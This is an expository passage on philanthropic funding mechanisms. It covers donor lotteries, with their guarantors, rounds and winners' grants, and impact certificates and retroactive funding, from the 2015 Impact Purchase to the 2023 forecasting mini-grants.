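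A winner also has options that a small donor lacks. Carl Shulman, who devised the lottery while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in *Donor lotteries demonstration and FAQ* that someone with $100,000 can ask for proposals, pay for a new position or get an hour of a charity director's time.

### Who covers an unfilled pool

Most donor lotteries have had a guarantor, a wealthier donor or fund that promises to make up the difference if the entries don't fill the pool. If entrants put $60,000 into a $100,000 pool, the guarantor holds the other 40% of the tickets. If one of the entrants wins, the guarantor adds $40,000. If the guarantor wins, it gains control of the entrants' $60,000. The 60% chance of paying $40,000 offsets the 40% chance of gaining $60,000, so the guarantee costs nothing on average, but the guarantor must be able to bear the risk.

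Because the pool is fixed, an entrant's odds and prize don't depend on who else enters. Shulman wrote in a comment on *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* that the organizers chose this design so that entrants wouldn't have to think about each other.

The guarantor has sometimes won. It won a $100,000 pool in the 2018–19 round, and the organizers set the money aside to back later lotteries.

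### The rounds from 2017 to 2025

Shulman had already suggested that small donors could use lotteries, financial derivatives or giving clubs to get the advantages of a large donor. In *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016), he pointed out that setting up a lottery takes effort too, and proposed that one person with a donor-advised fund set one up for many others. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered his own fund that December.

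The plan was a $100,000 pool, with Christiano covering any shortfall and keeping 1% for the risk. Eighteen people entered, contributing $100 to $5,050 each. Six of them worked at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, so even professional evaluators saw some use in it. The entries came to only $45,650, and Christiano reduced the pool to that amount in *Donor lottery details*. This guaranteed that one of the 18 would win and removed his risk, so he dropped the fee. The winner could still take a double-or-nothing bet for a chance at up to $100,000.

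To make cheating difficult, the two organizers used a random number that an American government agency would publish at noon on 15 January 2017. Christiano also posted a digital fingerprint of the terms beforehand, so that nobody could quietly change them after the draw. But no contract obliged him to send the money where the winner wanted, so the entrants relied on his reputation.

Later that year Shulman and Christiano asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to take over the lottery, according to *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*. The Centre's EA Funds project ran it until Giving What We Can took charge in 2022. Shulman provided the guarantee for the 2019–20 round from money he controlled at the Centre, according to *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery*.

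| Draw | Size of each pool |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 |
| January 2018 | $100,000 |
| January 2019 and January 2020 | $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2021 | $20,000, $100,000 and $500,000 |
| January 2022 and January 2023 | $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million |
| January 2024 | $100,000 |
| January 2025 | $200,000 |

The sharp drop after 2023 happened because the lottery lost its guarantor. Giving What We Can said that its previous benefactor was no longer providing the money, for reasons unrelated to the lottery. In the last round, 21 donors put in about $108,600, so the new guarantee had to cover almost half of the $200,000 pool, which an anonymous donor won.

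Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* lists no draw after January 2025. The charity has since stopped running the lottery as part of a wider cut to its projects, and no other public lottery seems to have replaced it by 2026. A group of friends can still hold their own draw, as Shulman suggested from the start.

### What the winners funded

Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on reasoning, won the first lottery with a contribution of $5,050. In his *Donor Lottery Debrief*, he says that if he had given the $5,050 directly, he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organizations he already knew. With nine times as much to give, he looked for projects that would do something different because of his money.

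He found the first recipient, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, through his job. It had hosted two workshops near Prague where he taught, and its volunteers had impressed him. In late 2017 he gave it $25,000, the largest donation it had received, to hire its first full-time employee. From conversations with one of its leaders, he later estimated that the hire would have taken at least eight months longer without the grant. The association went on to help organize a summer school and a research program in AI safety.

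He then held the other half of the money for more than two years. In April 2020 a friend told him about Epidemic Forecasting, a new group that wanted to help governments plan for Covid. It was deciding how many people to hire, and he thought the usual funders might take too long, so he committed the remaining $23,500. By August the group had published some research, and pharmaceutical companies had shortlisted it to help design vaccine trials.

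Telleen-Lawton thought his biggest mistake was not telling people he had money to give. Neither recipient knew he was looking until he or a friend found them. He also estimated that he missed at least $5,000 in investment gains by not paying attention to the money while he waited.

Adam Gleave, later a Manifund regrantor, won the $100,000 pool drawn in January 2018. He spent about 45 hours on his decision and described it in detail for other donors in *2017 donor lottery report* (2018). He supported the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war; the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; a group researching wild animal suffering; and AI Impacts. Four years later, AI Impacts got a much larger regrant from the Future Fund.

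NunoSempere (2021), in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, estimated that Gleave's grants were worth between half and four times as much as one particularly valuable research paper. The value of having Gleave win instead of another entrant was estimated at between slightly negative and half a paper. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the value came from someone having $100,000 to direct, and much less from that person being Gleave. But the estimates were partly guesses, and NunoSempere warned readers not to take them too seriously.

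Ross Rheingans-Yoo won $500,000 in January 2019. His *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1* appeared almost two years later and covered only the first of three or four planned phases of grants. He had hoped to learn where donors giving $100,000 to $1 million a year should direct their attention. Gleave's grant to ALLFED suggested that such donors could help very young organizations get going, but Rheingans-Yoo's own early attempts to do this were somewhat disappointing. He also looked into animal welfare.

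These write-ups cover about $650,000 in prizes, while in January 2022 two winners gained the right to direct $2.5 million, according to the wiki article *Donor lotteries*. The pools were not meant specifically for AI safety, and few of the grants described above went to it. AI Impacts is the only recipient that worked mainly on AI, although the Czech group's later programs also helped the field.

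### Testing the argument

The calculation at the beginning of this section assumes that a dollar does about as much good in a large grant as in a small one, which is clearly false in some cases. A group with a yearly budget of $50,000 would much rather have a guaranteed $10,000 from a loyal supporter than a 10% chance of $100,000. But a winner who runs out of good uses for large grants can split the pool into small ones. Shulman recommended aiming for $50,000 to $500,000, so the $2 million pools were too big by his standard. He thought that donors with millions would tend to overlook small opportunities.

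Splitting the pool doesn't help if the winner hasn't heard of the best small projects. Suppose each of the 20 donors knows one student who could make excellent use of $5,000. If they give separately, they fund all 20 students, but a lottery winner may know only one. Regranting spreads budgets among many people to use this kind of knowledge, while a donor lottery pools small budgets on the assumption that finding good projects takes work. Shulman accepted this limit and advised donors with special local knowledge to use it themselves.

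The assumption that research takes the same effort regardless of the sum being donated is only roughly true. Once Telleen-Lawton had $45,650, he was no longer satisfied with well-known charities that Open Philanthropy already supported, and his search became much longer. He found better options but took more than three years to spend the money, so a project that needed it in 2018 got none of it.

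Winners also may not do the research, since winning $100,000 doesn't free up a busy person's time. Kaufman (2022), in *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, reports that having more money to give had not led him to do more research. Gleave spent 45 hours, close to the 40 in the example, but this may not be typical, because a winner who spent only an hour would be less likely to publish a report. Giving What We Can offered winners advice and introductions to experienced grantmakers, and told people to enter only if they or someone they trusted would put in the time.

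A duty to publish might make winners more careful, but it might also put people off entering. *Should donor lottery winners write reports?* describes its author's dread of having to match Gleave's report. A rough model suggested that reports did about 300 times more good than harm, mostly by helping other donors choose. The author became unsure again after a reader, Denise Melchin, pointed out that people might trust a winner's judgment too much because the donation was large.

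Another reader thought reports like Gleave's probably did harm, because they would push winners towards grants that are easy to defend in public, which foundations already make. This reader guessed that winners could do two to ten times as much good by funding new, risky projects they knew about privately. Someone else replied that the typical entrant had no private information worth using. Telleen-Lawton's grants are some evidence against that, since he found both through people he knew. But he worked in a well-connected organization in the San Francisco Bay Area, which he thought had helped him a lot.

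### Other reasons to hesitate

One bad decision can waste the whole pool. Twenty separate donors are unlikely to all make the same mistake unless they follow the same recommendations. A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* suspected that one winner could therefore choose worse than the separate donors would have. The draw takes no account of skill, whereas a regranting program can choose people with good judgment. Shulman suggested replacing the random number with a bet on future events, so that better forecasters would win the money more often. Wasting money matters less than doing harm, because even $100,000 is tiny compared with what Coefficient Giving spends. Telleen-Lawton wanted to leave projects that risked doing real harm to funders with several reviewers.

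Some donors also dislike the idea that their money might go to a cause they don't believe in. Shulman responds with an example in which ten donors put in $10,000 each. Each donor has a 90% chance of seeing their $10,000 go where another donor chooses, and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of the others' money. These cancel out on average, so other causes gain nothing at the donor's expense. The argument fails if another entrant would use the money to do harm and would do it more effectively with a large sum. The Centre for Effective Altruism kept the right to reject a winner's recommendations, though it apparently never had to.

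People who always enter a lottery get less practice at choosing charities and have less to say when a friend asks where they give. A commenter on the 2017 announcement worried that explaining a complicated draw would persuade fewer people to start giving. Shulman's compromise was to give a little directly, for practice, and put the rest into the lottery.

Many donors could avoid all this by giving to a fund whose managers have already done the research. A lottery winner who can't find anything better can still give the whole pool to a fund, but someone who already expects to do this gains nothing from the draw. Gleave later joined the Long-Term Future Fund, so small donors who liked his judgment could then benefit from it by giving to the fund instead of hoping he would win again.

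## Impact certificates and retroactive funding: how they are meant to work

The winner of a donor lottery still has to predict which projects will succeed. A retroactive funder avoids this by paying for results after the work is done. But the people doing the work need money in the meantime, and impact certificates are meant to help them raise it.

The seller of a certificate is usually whoever did the work or plans to do it. They can sell the credit for the project's good effects whole or in shares. An investor buys shares early and hopes to resell them at a profit. The final buyer is a philanthropist or fund that wants to keep the credit.

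Christiano, who later hosted the first donor lottery, proposed impact certificates in 2014. In his version, a certificate is valid only if the people who did the work issued it and no other certificate covers the same work. The next year, he and Katja Grace of AI Impacts began buying certificates.

### A worked example

Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes an imaginary team that wants $5,000 to build a model for forecasting pandemics. An investor called Ivan buys $3,000 of shares at a price that values the whole project at $6,000, so he owns half. Other investors supply the rest. If that is exactly $2,000, they own a third and the team keeps a sixth.

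Three months later, the model correctly predicts the course of a new pandemic and helps hospitals respond. A foundation decides that the project did $18,000 worth of good and offers to buy every share at that valuation. Ivan gets $9,000 for his half, a profit of $6,000. The other investors get $6,000 and the team gets $3,000. If the model had failed, the foundation would have paid nothing and the investors would have lost their $5,000.

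For legal reasons, Ivan can't pocket his profit on Manifund and can only give it to charity.

### Prizes, bonds, grants and company shares

| Arrangement | When the funder pays | Who covers the costs until then | What the funder has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | Before the work | The funder | The grant |
| Prize | After the work | The people competing for it | Often a fixed sum for the winner |
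| Social impact bond | After the work | Investors | Repayment plus a premium, depending on results |
| Impact certificate | After the work | Investors, or the people doing the work | Often nothing |

Impact certificates most closely resemble social impact bonds. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unusual funding models*, a government or donor commits to repaying the bond investors before those investors pay for the service. Certificate investors may have no such commitment, but they can sell their certificates to anyone who values the result.

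Winning a prize is much like holding an impact certificate until a retroactive funder buys it, but the certificate's owner can sell part of it earlier to cover living expenses.

Certificates also resemble company shares, since people can divide and trade them. But a share is a claim on whatever the company earns in future, while a certificate covers one piece of work. *Why certificates?* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) compares buying a certificate to buying a car rather than a share in the carmaker.

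### What an investor should pay

An investor who wants to break even on average should pay at most

chance of success × chance that a buyer appears if it succeeds × expected payment ÷ (1 + yearly return)^years of waiting

The yearly return is what the investor could have earned elsewhere. Suppose Ivan gives the forecasting model a 50% chance of success, expects to wait a year and could have earned 10% on another investment. If he is sure that the foundation will pay $18,000 for a success, his half is worth 0.5 × $9,000 ÷ 1.1, or about $4,090, so $3,000 is a good price. The next table shows how that value changes when he is less sure that the foundation will pay.

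| Chance of a buyer | Value of Ivan's half | Value of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,091 | $8,182 |
| 50% | $2,045 | $4,091 |
| 10% | $409 | $818 |

With a 10% chance of a buyer, the team could sell every share and still raise only $818 of the $5,000 it needs, even though the project is as good as before. To raise the full amount at those odds, the team would need investors to expect any buyer to pay $110,000 instead of $18,000. If they expect $18,000, the team can raise $5,000 only if they think a buyer is at least 61% likely.

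The rule assumes Ivan cares only about his average return. A cautious investor would pay less, and one who wanted to support the project anyway might pay more. People who fund their own work face the same calculation. Leong (2020) points out in *Making Impact Purchases Viable* that near-certain payment makes a huge difference to whether someone starts a project, while a small chance makes almost none.

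### The argument for certificates

Proponents of impact certificates argue that results are easier to judge than plans. In *Impact Markets*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example that penicillin obviously worked and flying cars didn't. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, add that a funder who pays afterwards has less need to check that recipients are keeping their promises. Paying afterwards also rewards people for good work rather than for skill at raising money, which grant applications reward.

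They paid strictly for ex post value, however good the bet had looked beforehand. When a reader asked about a $1 lottery ticket, bought for charity, that had an expected value of $2 and then lost, they replied that its certificate would be worth nothing after the draw.

Retroactive funding works best when a project's value is easier to judge afterwards than at the start. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023), which develops a system for recording certificates, recommends ordinary grants or payments for agreed milestones when evaluators will know no more afterwards than they did at the start. AI safety is somewhere in between. It is now easy to see that researchers use Neuronpedia, which started with $2,500 from Chen, but people can still disagree about whether such tools make an AI catastrophe less likely.

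Somebody still has to make predictions. In this argument investors do, and they may know more than the funder and are risking their own money. A regrantor may have just as much local knowledge but is spending a donor's money. Kuhn's *Explaining impact purchases* compares a certificate to a shirt. If a tailor runs out of cloth, he loses the sale and the customer loses nothing. With certificates, the loss likewise falls on the investor or the person doing the work.

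Alexander shows how a foundation and an investor could both gain. Suppose many malaria projects each need $1 million, and a quarter of them will succeed. A foundation that picks no better than chance has to spend $4 million on four projects to get one success on average. An investor who picks winners half the time has to spend only $2 million on two. If the foundation buys the successful project from this investor for $3 million, it saves $1 million and the investor makes $1 million.

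This works only if the investor is better than the foundation at choosing projects. When everyone can see that a project is good, the investor adds only speed, and the foundation pays extra for something it could have funded itself.

Christiano and Grace bought only finished work and acknowledged that this did not solve the problem of start-up money. They suggested that people could start with small projects and expand after each success, fund the work themselves, or find an interested philanthropist to finance it.

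Prices are also meant to help people decide what is worth doing. Christiano and Grace bought half of Kuhn's review of research on donation matching. In *Impact purchase first round results*, they wrote that the price suggested about $1,200 would buy an equally good investigation. Someone who could produce a similar review for $800 would then know it was worth doing, and a donor who knew of a better use for $1,200 would know to spend it there. The figure was meant to include the full cost of the author's time. People usually write such reviews for less because they also want them to exist, so an ordinary fee would understate the cost.

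If many people trade a certain kind of good, its price should settle at the cost of producing a little more of it, but if there is only one buyer, the price mostly reflects that buyer's preferences.

The last part of the argument is that certificates keep researchers from selling the same good twice. If two researchers together do $4,000 worth of good, but either alone would do $1,000 worth, each can truthfully say that $3,000 of the good would not have happened without them. A funder who paid each of them for their counterfactual impact would spend $6,000 on $4,000 worth of good. Requiring the two to divide one certificate into shares that add up to 100% prevents this.

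This also affects what they choose to work on. If each could do $2,500 worth of good alone on another project, they would do more good apart. Paying each $3,000 would still keep them together, but splitting $4,000 between them would not.

A certificate doesn't determine how contributors should divide the credit. A reader told Christiano and Grace that several people had each saved Harvard's student effective altruism group from collapse at different times. Each of them could have asked to be paid for everything the group did afterward. Christiano and Grace replied that they didn't expect to buy collaborative projects. They also thought that neither an employer nor an employee could sell a certificate for the employee's work unless they had agreed in advance. Much AI safety research has several authors, an employer and a few donors, who would have to negotiate over any certificates for it.

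### When a seller should accept an offer

Selling a certificate doesn't undo the project, so the seller of finished work could accept $1 and come out ahead. In *$10k of Experimental EA Funding*, Christiano and Grace asked applicants to act as if it did, and to accept an offer if and only if they would be willing to undo the project's humanitarian impact in exchange for the money.

Suppose a researcher has written a guide for people entering AI safety, and thinks she would need $400 to do something else equally useful. If someone offers her $700 for the guide's impact certificate, she should sell, because she could spend $400 to replace the good she gave up and keep the other $300. She should turn down an offer of $200 because it wouldn't cover the replacement.

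The rule keeps prices tied to costs. If authors took whatever they could get for guides they had already written, the price would fall towards zero, and nobody could count on selling the next guide for enough to cover the time it took. *Losing a certificate* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) aims for a price equal to both the cost of achieving a little more of the same good and the amount donors are willing to pay for it. It concedes that someone who cares only about consequences should in some sense always take the money, but says that if the offer is too low, they should perhaps hand it back, presumably because the buyer could do more good with it.

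The sellers also had to name their minimum price honestly. To encourage this, Christiano and Grace (2015), in *The (reverse) auction*, start with a very high price per unit of impact and lower it until the expected purchases fit the budget. A seller's asking price affects whether a sale happens but can't raise the offer. If the auction prices the researcher's guide at $700, she gets $700 whether she asks for $400 or $600, and nothing if she asks for $800. If the auction prices it at $200, asking for $100 would only get her a sale she didn't want.

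Buyers paid Kuhn for half of his review, even though it was a blog post that anyone can read for free. He told readers to now consider the review only half as much of a good deed on his part, but he knew that most people might go on giving him nearly all the credit. He thought the buyers were mainly paying to encourage him to do more work of this kind. The certificate stopped him from selling more than 100% of the review.

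The writer Ben Hoffman liked the idea for a more personal reason. He did not want to take money for a plan he might abandon if he learned something new, but he wrote in *Minimum viable impact purchases* that he was comfortable accepting money for past work, with no promises about the future.

### Vitalik Buterin's standing buyer

Christiano and Grace had $10,000 to spend over one year, so people had little reason to start a project in the hope of selling to them later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a buyer that would keep buying. In 2021 he worked on the plan with Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum. They wanted a "Results Oracle", an organization that would reward projects after they had proved useful.

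The Oracle could pay the people responsible for a project directly, or it could guarantee a minimum price for a token that the project had sold earlier, so that the token's buyers would share the reward. According to the wiki article *Certificate of impact*, trading in the tokens then works as a prediction market on how much the Oracle will pay. The Oracle can reward the same project more than once, and other funders can add to the reward.

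Optimism later built a version of this. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a large-scale experiment in decentralized governance. It rewards projects that have been valuable to Ethereum and Optimism users and pays them in Optimism's own tokens, so an investor has to guess how many tokens a project will get and what they will be worth.

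A permanent buyer needs a way to decide what was useful. In remarks quoted in P2P Foundation's *Optimism*, Buterin described a debate over whether the voters should be experts who understand the network deeply or almost anyone who has taken a significant part in it. A small panel of experts would somewhat resemble a central funder's committee, except that it would meet after the work was done, and it would still have trouble measuring the results. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* accepts that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be, but warns that this reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

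### Scott Alexander's list of choices

Alexander wanted to run a round of his grant program, ACX Grants, using impact certificates, and found that the theory left many practical questions open.

One question was who could invest. Alexander's lawyer told him that certificates were unregistered securities, which Americans can legally sell to accredited investors, roughly people who earn more than $200,000 a year. Alexander hoped to attract venture capital firms eventually but expected to start with people like Google engineers who were interested in effective altruism. The income rule fits badly with the argument about local knowledge, because the person who knows which graduate student is doing the best work may well be another graduate student, who probably earns too little to invest.

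Dividing a certificate into shares lets people invest smaller sums, but some projects, such as building a medicine factory, produce nothing if they are only half funded. Alexander therefore favored an assurance contract, in which investors pay only if enough of them sign up to cover the whole cost, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. He also noticed that a plan to expand could deter a project's first investors. Suppose a team raises $1 million and ends malaria in Senegal, a result worth $5 million. It then sells another $9 million of the same shares for a wider campaign, which fails. The first investors own a tenth of the shares, so they get back only $500,000 of their $1 million, even though they were right about Senegal. Selling separate shares for the expansion avoids this.

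The starting price determines who gets the profit. If a project sells its shares for exactly what it needs, and everyone knows the shares will be worth five times as much, the quickest buyers can pay $100 a share and resell at $499. An auction gives that profit to the project instead.

Manifund chose an auction. In one of its examples, a project needs at least $5,000 and gets four bids:

| Amount bid | Highest valuation the bidder accepts | Result |
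|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | Buys a sixth |
| $3,000 | $8,000 | Buys half |
| $2,000 | $6,000 | Buys a third |
| $3,000 | $5,000 | Gets nothing |

The top three bids are enough to buy the whole project at a valuation of $6,000, so all three bidders pay that price.

Auctions can make founders rich, and Alexander was torn about this. The prospect of profit might draw talented people into charity work. But if founders generally kept half the shares for themselves, he estimated that projects would cost philanthropists about twice as much. One of his reviewers mentioned an AI safety researcher on an ordinary six-figure salary whose work might be worth $10 million a year to large foundations. A successful market might force foundations to pay closer to that for the same work.

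Alexander sketched a compromise, though he didn't much like it either. Investors would compete to fund a project by accepting a smaller share of it. One might offer the full $1 million for 25% and another for 21%. If the project turned out to be worth $5 million, the second investor would receive $1.05 million. The founders would keep the other 79% as a mark of their contribution, but the final buyers would agree not to pay for that share.

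He also had to decide how the final buyer would pay. The buyer could negotiate with each shareholder, but a foundation with no competitors could play them off against each other. Under Buterin's price floor, the buyer would announce that a project was worth, for example, $5 million and buy any share at that valuation, so someone with a 1% share could always get $50,000.

The buyer still needs a way to arrive at the $5 million. With a fixed rate, such as $1,000 for every life saved, investors know what to expect, but the rate doesn't cover work like lobbying to prevent a future pandemic. Alexander also considered a looser scale, with $500,000 for an important insight into AI alignment and $100,000 for a minor one, using past discoveries as examples. This would cover more kinds of work, but investors would have to guess where a discovery would fall on the scale.

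Investors also need to know how much the buyer can spend in total. If a funder sets aside $1 million and investors put $10 million into projects, the investors will get back 10 cents on the dollar on average, however good the projects are. Astral Codex Ten therefore preferred large funders that could buy every deserving project, and ideally many of them, so that investors wouldn't suffer much if one got a new chief executive with different tastes.

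### Hypercerts

Buyers also need to know exactly what a certificate covers and whether anyone has sold the same thing before. Hypercerts are public records designed to show this. *Hypercerts* (davidad, 2022) proposed them as a shared ledger that would work with any funding method.

The Hypercerts Foundation's 2023 draft gives each hypercert six fields: who did the work, what they did, when they did it, which of its effects the hypercert covers, over what period, and what rights the owner gets. Someone who protects 200 trees could create one hypercert for the effect on carbon dioxide and another for every other effect, including biodiversity. Different funders could then pay for the effects they care about, but sellers could not leave out the harmful ones.

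A hypercert doesn't state how much good the work did. Someone who protected trees might claim that this removed five tons of carbon dioxide, while an independent evaluator who found that some of the trees were sick might estimate four. Funders can see both estimates. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be accurate, and a funder that hasn't paid yet has more use for an accurate evaluation than a funder that wants to show its grant succeeded.

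Two hypercerts should never cover the same work and effects. But anyone can create one, so the foundation planned software that would help evaluators find and resolve overlaps. The owner can "retire" a hypercert, which prevents it from being sold again and proves that the owner is the final buyer.

Hypercerts began as tokens on blockchains, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies. In 2025 the Hypercerts Foundation began putting them on the technology behind the social network Bluesky, as its *December 2025* (2025) explains. A redesign also allows hypercerts without tokens, and the foundation now presents them mainly as shared records of work, evidence and evaluations. A funder that makes ordinary grants could use these records without anyone trading a certificate.

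## What happened when impact certificates were tried

Between 2015 and 2024, people connected with effective altruism ran at least seven trials of impact certificates. Most involved a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of dollars, and few of the projects had much to do with AI safety.

### The Impact Purchase, 2015

Christiano and Grace (2015) planned to spend $10,000 on finished work over the year, in ten rounds of $1,000. The first round brought eight submissions, including a comparison of caffeine with the drug modafinil, a chapter of a doctoral thesis and a $100 donation to charity. They set three aside as too hard to evaluate. One of these came from someone who had persuaded others to translate papers into Portuguese, and Christiano and Grace couldn't separate his contribution from the translators'.

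They bought two certificates. Kuhn got $600 for half of his review of donation matching. Habryka got $400 for 3% of his work organizing parties to mark the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that has drawn many people into the movement.

To compare a blog post with a set of parties, the buyers estimated how much each would add to charitable donations. They thought that a full understanding of donation matching would be worth $6,000 a year, that Kuhn's post had supplied about a thirtieth of it, and that the benefit would last three years, for a total of $600. For the parties, they multiplied 1,300 guests by $15 each and credited Habryka with a quarter of the result, or about $5,000. *Impact purchase first round results* acknowledges that nearly all of these numbers were guesses. With only $1,000 to spend, the buyers also found it hard to make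 even rough estimates quickly enough to justify the effort.

The organizers expected valuing projects to get easier once they had past prices for comparison, but prices varied between rounds. In The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase round 2*, they valued the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne at $70,000 and bought a small share at that price. One round later they paid $1,700 for another seventieth of it, which implies a price of $119,000 for the same work. The organizers' account of the third round also records two outside buyers and $700 of resold certificates.

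By December, The Impact Purchase (2015) had spent only half its money and was getting few new applicants. It put the remaining $5,000 into one simplified round, in which sellers wrote a single sentence about their work, named a price, and then haggled instead of going through an auction.

### Buying forum posts, 2022

In the next trial, in summer 2022, buyers were also offering to pay for finished work. Dony Christie and Dawn Drescher, who ran a project called Impact Markets, offered to buy the impact of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. They limited the trial to one website and moderated it themselves so that they could spot any harmful effects before trying anything bigger.

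Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* lists the purchased certificates, which Impact Markets split equally with Chen and Manifold. The certificates were for posts on topics including newborn deaths, electricity in Africa and factories for plant-based meat. One post discussed how slowly good conversations about advanced AI were spreading among machine learning researchers.

Their platform later specialized in AI safety, first as AI Safety Impact Markets and then as the AI Safety GiveWiki, and no longer centered on selling certificates. GiveWiki collected the donation records of more than 200 people, combined them with evaluations of how the projects had turned out, and ranked AI safety projects for other donors. About 50 donors, with a combined budget of $614,401 for possible donations, said they wanted to use the rankings. GiveWiki told people who registered their past donations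 that they would probably influence less than 10% of that money.

### The forecasting mini-grants, 2023

Scott Alexander and Manifold ran the first of these trials in which investors paid for new projects. They chose forecasting projects because Alexander felt able to judge them, and promised to spend between $20,000 and $40,000 on the successful ones. In March 2023, accredited investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges estimated what each project had been worth, and the sponsors offered to buy all its shares for the median estimate.

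The medians added up to $21,125, and at those prices investors made money on only one project. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, by $10,000 in total, which made those two profitable as well. Astral Codex Ten gives enough detail to follow the money in four cases:

| Project | Invested | Paid back |
|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
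| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for college students (largest investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet on Manifold | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| A paper on forecasting the long-run effects of social programs | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Investors as a group still lost money. Some founders had kept shares, so part of the final $31,125 went to them. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio alone received about $4,300, which leaves at most about $26,800 for investors, who had paid $33,220.

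The biggest investment was $8,000 to subsidize betting on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. The founder did what he had promised, but the judges couldn't see why anyone needed it. Chen pointed out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that a relative of the founder had put in $7,400 of the $8,000. For the other projects, investors had paid about $26,000 for work that the judges valued at $21,000 to $31,000, which Chen thought was reasonable.

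At the other extreme, one founder had raised $540 and promised code, data, models and a paper, but had released none of them when the judges made their decisions. The founder blamed distraction and perfectionism, and admitted badly overestimating how much time $540 could buy.

The valuation of the project that returned 25 times its price depended heavily on the judges' assumptions. Max Morawski expected about ten students in his classes and got 60. Alexander supposed that Morawski taught for three years and that 5% of his students over that time, about nine people, became committed to the movement. Perhaps four of them would not have found it otherwise. If one of the four gave away a tenth of their income for life and another took a useful job, the classes might be worth $100,000. Most of the judges chose figures between $5,000 and $10,000. Alexander had marked the project down because it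 was only loosely about forecasting and because such calculations make recruiting people look better than any other use of money.

One reader found it close to parody that a panel of rationalists had judged teaching rationality enormously valuable without checking what became of the students. Alexander replied that he had expected a few people to turn up once and drift away, so 60 students was already impressive. Waiting to see how the students' careers turned out would have taken decades, and he compared the investor to someone who buys into a new company and sells while it is still growing.

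Morawski got none of the $7,500 because he had sold the whole project to his investor, Benjamin Cosman, for $300. Alexander regretted this and invited Morawski to ask him separately for help with other expenses.

### A project nobody funded

Unlike Morawski, who had set his price too low, Marcel asked too much for The Base Rate Times, a forecast-based news site he founded and Becker also supported. He wouldn't sell at a valuation below $20,000, and nobody thought the site was worth that much. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000, which would have made it one of the most successful projects in the round.

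The investors were right to turn Marcel down, since they would have lost 70% of their money at his price. But a grantmaker could have asked what the site would cost to build and paid that amount, which is why Alexander counted the episode against certificates. With an ordinary grant, Marcel wouldn't have had to guess what a panel of judges would think of his site half a year later.

A reader suggested that every founder sell a standard 75% and keep the rest, so that the auction would set the price and the founder would only have to accept or reject it. Manifund liked the idea of a standard split. This one would have given Morawski about $1,900 of the $7,500, but it wouldn't have helped Marcel if he had still refused every offer below $20,000.

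### An unfinished project

Devansh Mehta, an investigative journalist, raised money to measure the costs and benefits of three nonprofits around Auroville, an international commune in southern India. By the time the judges looked at his project, he was instead building a marketplace for certificates in the results of Indian citizen journalism. If a report about unpaid wages got the workers paid, for example, a donor could buy a certificate for that result. He had designs and some code that turned newsrooms' records into hypercerts, but no working prototype and no sales.

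Certificates allowed him to change direction like this. In an update to Mehta's *Verifying and Quantifying the Outcomes of Nonprofits*, he said funders of a regular grant would have been aghast at how far he had moved from his proposal.

Four of the five judges suggested fairly small sums. The fifth, the Manifund regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, suggested $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median was $1,000. Abramovitch had become a judge because he was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster.

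Chen thought $50,000 was crazy for some mock-ups and connecting code. Abramovitch explained that he saw a 5% to 10% chance of the project becoming worth more than $1 million, and 5% of $1 million is $50,000. Chen then found the figure fairly reasonable but objected that Abramovitch was paying for what the project might do in future. However, the judges had been instructed to consider what an unfinished project's progress suggested about its eventual results.

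So the judges were making the same kind of prediction that retroactive funding is supposed to make unnecessary, and Alexander felt that he had failed both Mehta and the concept. He let Mehta and his main investor, Carl Saldanha, either take the $1,000 or keep their certificates and sell them once the project had gone as far as it would go, for between $0 and $10,000. If success would bring the full $10,000 and failure nothing, waiting was worth more on average only if success was more than 10% likely. They seem to have waited, since Mehta later reported a finished prototype and hoped that Saldanha could still profit from the certificates he held.

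### How the organizers rated the first market

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, and Chen gave it 6. Manifund gave it 7 in its review at the end of 2023, because every step from investment to payment had worked.

Alexander's main worry was that he and Chen often disagreed with the investors' choices. The investors' only job was to predict what the judges would value, but the judges thought much of the money had gone to the wrong projects. One reader proposed that the judges publish a first impression of every proposal before anyone invested, which would probably have saved most of the $8,000 spent on Polymarket. Alexander replied that his last full grant round had drawn 500 applications, and that commenting on each would take longer than judging them in the usual way.

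Chen was disappointed that nobody had funded a proposal he liked, which aimed to help small groups make decisions. Afterward, he thought a startup incubator, which chooses its projects carefully, might be better than an open market at this early stage. But he also suspected that limiting the round to accredited investors had kept out many people with good judgment.

Five people with similar interests judged small projects after half a year, so the trial provides little evidence about how a large market with many buyers would behave. It did show that investors would put up some money on a blogger's promise. The blogger specified an amount, a date and a subject, which organizers of later trials didn't always do.

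### Essay contests and the Manifold Community Fund

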